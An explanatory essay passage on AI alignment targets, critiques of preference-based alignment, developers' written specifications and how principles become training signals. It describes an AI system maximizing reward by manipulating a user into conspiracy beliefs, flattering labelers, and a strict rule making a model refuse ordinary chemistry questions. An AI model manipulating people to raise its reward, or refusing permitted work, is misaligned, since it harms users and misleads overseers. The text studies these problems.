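| Reward function | Ranking | Sort responses by reward | Discards the sizes of the gaps |
| Reward function | Distribution | Reweight the reference policy by exp(r/β) | Discards the constant for each prompt, and the scale if β is unknown |
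| Reward function | Policy | Maximize average reward with no penalty | Discards everything except which behavior is best |
| Ranking | Reward function | Choose numbers in the same order | Adds gaps that the ranking doesn't contain |
| Ranking | Distribution | Use best-of-n sampling | Adds frequencies that depend on n and the reference policy |
| Ranking | Policy | Always give the top response | Discards the order of the others |
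| Distribution | Reward function | Take β times the log of each probability relative to the reference policy | Adds a scale and a baseline, through β and the reference policy |
| Distribution | Ranking | Sort responses by probability | Discards how often each should appear |
| Distribution | Policy | Train the model to sample from it | Discards nothing for single responses; for agents, adds behavior in situations the distribution doesn't cover |
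| Policy | Reward function | Infer rewards from behavior | Adds assumptions about which actions are mistakes |
| Policy | Ranking | Sort responses by how often the policy gives them | Discards the frequencies, and adds the assumption that common responses are better |
| Policy | Distribution | Record the results in one environment | Discards behavior in situations that never arise there |

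## Written principles and the case against starting from preferences

Developers usually derive all four targets from a record of what people prefer. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that this is a poor starting point, however carefully developers convert the record afterward. A person may have no preference between two options, may form one only when asked, or may change her mind because of the system trying to satisfy her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with norms that suit its role and that the people it affects can agree on.

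### Options that a person can't compare

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues show that someone can find neither of two options better without finding them equally good. In their example, a woman can stay in a democracy where she is at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Slightly improving one option can distinguish the two cases. If the countries were exactly equal for her, an extra $100 for staying would make her choose to stay, but for most people it wouldn't.

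The completeness axiom rules out such gaps, but experiments that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite have found them in real people. No reward function can represent these gaps. Suppose the woman has to answer every comparison and picks at random when she can't compare the options. She chooses staying over moving half the time, and staying with $100 over moving half the time, but always chooses staying with $100 over staying without it. The first two results imply that all three options have the same reward, which contradicts the third.

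A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these comparisons ranks staying with $100 first, leaving the country second and staying without the $100 last. An adviser that used those scores would tell her to leave, but to stay if somebody offered her $100.

Giving each option two scores, one for freedom and one for security, avoids this. Staying might score 9 and 2, and moving 2 and 9. Suppose one option is better than another only if it scores at least as high on both and higher on one. Then the $100 improves staying but doesn't make it better than moving. But the adviser can't tell from these scores which option to recommend. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant would help her understand the choice and let her decide.

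They accept a single reward for narrower tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade price against quality or time against comfort. They worry about assistants that help someone across her whole life. An assistant that maximizes its total reward over many tasks could increase that total by steering her toward requests that are easy to satisfy. One proposed remedy is to make the assistant's own preferences incomplete, so that it ranks ways of doing its current task but not one series of tasks against another. Nobody has shown how to build this at scale.

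### Preferences formed on request

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a decision as having three stages. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as honesty or beauty, then weighs the results against each other where she can, and finally chooses. A comparison records only the choice. If a reader picks the shorter of two medical answers, she may be in a hurry, or she may have noticed a mistake in the longer one. The model should handle the next question differently depending on which reason she had.

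People can also weigh the same considerations differently on another day or when asked a different question. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, notes that preferences drift during and after labeling and depend on how the choice is framed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted short stories. The same people might answer differently if asked whether a company should offer such a model, because they would then consider the stories' authors as well as themselves.

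People who label data for RLHF judge which response is more helpful, truthful or harmless, often following pages of instructions. They rarely report what they would personally like. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that RLHF already trains models toward norms, and that it is usually misdescribed as alignment with human preferences. So they want developers to keep collecting comparisons, but to treat them as evidence about a standard.

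### Raising a score by changing the person

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that can change the preferences by which people judge them. In its main example, a system can at each step show Bob a conspiracy theory, which makes him a believer, or leave him alone, which returns him to his original views. With his original views, Bob gives a step 10 points if the system leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him a theory. As a believer, he gives 100 points for a theory and −100 for being left alone.

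Suppose training maximizes the sum of the scores that Bob gives at the time, much as some recommender systems maximize clicks. The first theory costs 100 points, because Bob still has his original views when he judges it. Every later one earns 100. Over n steps, the two policies earn

- showing him theories: −100 + 100 × (n − 1)
- leaving him alone: 10 × n

Over two steps, leaving him alone wins by 20 points to 0. Over three steps, showing him theories wins by 100 to 30, and its lead keeps growing. The best policy is therefore to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though every score accurately reports what he thinks when he gives it. The totals for ten steps depend on whose views count:

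| Whose views judge each step | Always show theories | Always leave him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original views | −1,000 | 100 |
| Bob's views at the time | 800 | 100 |
| Bob's views as a believer | 1,000 | −1,000 |

The middle row adds the original Bob's points to the believer's, though nothing shows that the two sets of points are on the same scale. Comparing different people's gains and losses raises the same problem, but here the comparison is between two versions of Bob.

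Always judging by a person's original views protects Bob, but it fails in other cases. If Bob had started as a believer, the system would try to keep him one, even if he later changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that maximizes his original reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he scores every step −10.

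Using a person's final views is riskier still. Bob's conversion then scores higher after a single step, by 100 points to 10. Carroll and colleagues compare this to RLHF for chatbots, since labelers judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Considering only the next step doesn't remove the problem. Clickbait raises engagement immediately but later reduces readers' trust in the website, so a system that ignores the future is more likely to use it.

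The same numbers also fit a case where influence seems welcome. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. After it nudges her anyway, she has more energy and wants the nudges to continue. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob, but no formula that uses only the scores and the effects of each action can treat the two cases differently.

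Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits objectionable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be useful. One of the cautious objectives allows a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. For both Bob and Diana, the only policy that meets this condition is doing nothing.

### What a better-informed person would want

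Preferences might still be the right target if the system used the ones a person would have with more information and more time to think. If Bob believes a theory because he has seen only the evidence for it, his opinion after seeing the rest of the evidence is a better guide to what he should be shown. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution for people whose preferences change because they learn something.

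To infer such preferences, a system needs assumptions about how people's actions depart from them. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that favoring simple explanations doesn't supply these assumptions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and attention. A decision made after long thought would then be stronger evidence of someone's values than a hasty one, and it would be implausible that a chess player is trying to lose.

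But people's preferences can change without their becoming better or worse informed. Derek could know everything about a poet's life, both before and after he became a poet, and still want that life before and hate it after. People also change what they value by raising children, taking up a religion, or slowly getting used to bad conditions. More information doesn't show which of their preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues add that no labeler is fully informed, impartial and calm, as philosophers have described ideal judges, so developers have no such judgments to train on or to check their inferences against.

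### Norms for a role

In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. Her preferences don't settle which request the assistant should follow, but a norm could, such as reminding her of the first request and then placing the order. People can argue about whether this is a good norm without measuring how strongly Alice wanted either thing.

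Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that general-purpose assistants follow an ideal of good assistance. Such an assistant doesn't presume to know what a person wants, respects her values as well as her immediate requests, lets those values change without manipulating them, and refuses to harm other people for her. Other systems would follow other norms, such as the rules of the road for a self-driving car. The people affected would negotiate these norms. Where a system has little effect on outsiders, people who disagree could use different systems.

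Someone still has to weigh the norms against each other. Halpern and colleagues point out that writing a constitution for a model already involves combining people's views about principles, and that applying it takes discretion when principles conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people will agree on principles more easily than on a single scale for ranking every outcome. That is plausible, but partly because a principle such as "be considerate" leaves out the cases people argue about.

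When actual agreement is too slow or costly, they suggest using norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. Working out what people would agree to poses much the same difficulty for a developer as working out what a better-informed Bob would want.

### The documents that developers publish

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the spec's central part is a chain of command, which gives each instruction a level of authority based on whether it comes from OpenAI, a developer or a user. Developers and users can't override hard rules, such as the one against helping to build a bomb, but they can override defaults. For example, if a user asks the model to roast him, his request takes priority over a default against abuse.

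The post also says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal and that the company doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. The Spec is therefore closer to a description of a policy than to a reward function for the model to maximize.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganizes the Model Spec around five values: being faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open about what the model does, supporting human agency, and taking care over the people its work affects. OpenAI says it made the change because models increasingly need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand people's intentions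 and preferences. Preferences thus remain important, but the model must interpret them according to written principles.

The revision defines support for human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This definition seems to count against converting Bob, but it is less clear whether it permits nudging Diana.

Anthropic takes a similar approach with its constitution for Claude. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's revision of its Model Spec, describes the constitution as a set of written principles that guides Claude's behavior and makes the values behind that behavior more transparent.

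### Three ways to train on a text

Neither company's text is a mathematical target, so developers have to turn it into one. Suppose a text contains two principles, "be direct" and "be considerate." The responses rank A, B, C from best to worst on directness and B, C, A on consideration, which are the rankings of the two groups in our original population of 100 people. Suppose the developer gives directness 51% of the weight and consideration 49%.

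One way to use written principles is Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022. A judge model decides which of two responses better fits a principle, and developers fit a reward model to its choices. If the judge applies directness to 51% of comparisons of each pair and consideration to the rest, its choices match the votes of the 100 people exactly. The reward model therefore still ranks B first, but the Borda rule now combines the principles instead of the people's votes.

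A second route scores each response against a rubric, which is a list of criteria with weights. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a grader model checks a response against each criterion, and the weighted result becomes the reward for reinforcement learning. Suppose the grader gives the best response on each principle 1, the middle one 0.5 and the worst 0. Then

- A scores 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 0 = 0.51
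- B scores 0.51 × 0.5 + 0.49 × 1 = 0.745
- C scores 0.51 × 0 + 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.245

These numbers equal the Borda scores, so they give the same order as the first route. But the gaps between them are smaller than those in the fitted reward model, and RLHF uses the gaps.

In the third route, a model writes examples that fit the text. Constitutional AI also includes this step. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the model criticizes its own responses, revises them and then learns to imitate the revisions. If revising for directness always produces A and revising for consideration always produces B, a model that imitates the revisions perfectly gives A 51% of the time and never gives C.

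The table shows the ideal result of each route. The first two rows assume β = 1 and a reference policy that gives each response equally often.

| Route | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge pairs, fit a reward model, then use RLHF | 29% | 58% | 13% |
| Score with a rubric, then use RLHF | 33% | 42% | 25% |
| Imitate revised examples | 51% | 49% | 0% |

All three models come from the same two principles with the same weights. The rubric result also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If the grader scored out of 10 instead of out of 1 and β stayed the same, B's share would rise from 42% to 91%.

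Revision has an advantage this example doesn't show, which is that the reviser can write a fourth response that is both direct and considerate. A judge or grader can only reward responses the model already produces at least occasionally. But imitating revisions doesn't teach the model which departures from the text are serious, while a rubric can if its weights reflect how much each criterion matters.

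### How faithfully training carries the text over

Training can follow a written rule closely when a program can check compliance. Lambert gives the example of a prompt asking for a description of the ocean in all lowercase letters. Developers generate one response with the lowercase instruction and one without it, and a program confirms which one complies, so no human or AI has to judge the pair. He reports that in narrow areas like this, such pairs can work better than pairs judged for overall quality.

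No program can check whether a reply is considerate, so a judge model has to interpret the word, and a developer can test its interpretation only against human judgments, which are fallible too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want formal theories of how to reason about norms, which could be used to check a model's arguments step by step. Logicians have developed several such theories, but the work of combining them with machine learning is largely unfinished.

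OpenAI acknowledged in March 2026 that its released models didn't fully follow the Spec, and gave four reasons. Training may lag behind the latest version of the text, it can accidentally teach conflicting behavior, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI said its current models don't yet fully reflect the October revision either, and that it is exploring new ways to train them on the principles.

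To measure the gap, OpenAI released test scenarios in March, with a few examples for as many of the Spec's statements as possible. Newer models complied more often than older ones. OpenAI considers most of this improvement real, though a small part comes from testing older models on rules written after their training. The scores are for finished models trained with several techniques, so they can't show whether judging pairs, grading or writing examples works best for teaching a model to follow the Spec. Lambert calls the link between training data and behavior "largely unaudited," because companies keep most of their data and methods private.

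The examples in a text can also leave its meaning open. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, which several considerations support, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. In the rubric, for instance, an example in which B is better than C fits any weights, because B does better on both principles, while one in which A is better than B would show that directness has more than two thirds of the weight.

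### The numbers that a text leaves out

A chain of command ranks instructions by priority. A model that strictly followed a hard rule against helping to build weapons would refuse almost any chemistry question, much as a strict rule could keep the hospital robot at its charging station. A useful model must take some risk, but this ranking doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable.

When considerations have no strict order, written principles leave out the exchange rates between them. The Spec tells agents to favor reversible actions and to finish tasks quickly. Suppose an agent can free up a disk by deleting old files in a minute or by archiving them in an hour. The right choice depends on how much delay is acceptable to keep the files recoverable. A list of values also doesn't determine how often each acceptable response should appear. Miso and Luna could both be helpful names for a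 cat, but that doesn't determine whether the model should suggest them equally often or always suggest Miso.

OpenAI defends leaving such matters to judgment. It describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation," written mainly for people to read and debate, and argues that no single mechanical rule covers gray areas. It compares the Spec to a constitution, which courts must interpret as new cases arise. People can also discuss a sentence about reversible actions much more easily than a table of weights. But training requires numbers, so developers who use a rubric and a KL penalty must choose the weights, the scale of the scores and β. Two companies could choose differently while publishing the same text.
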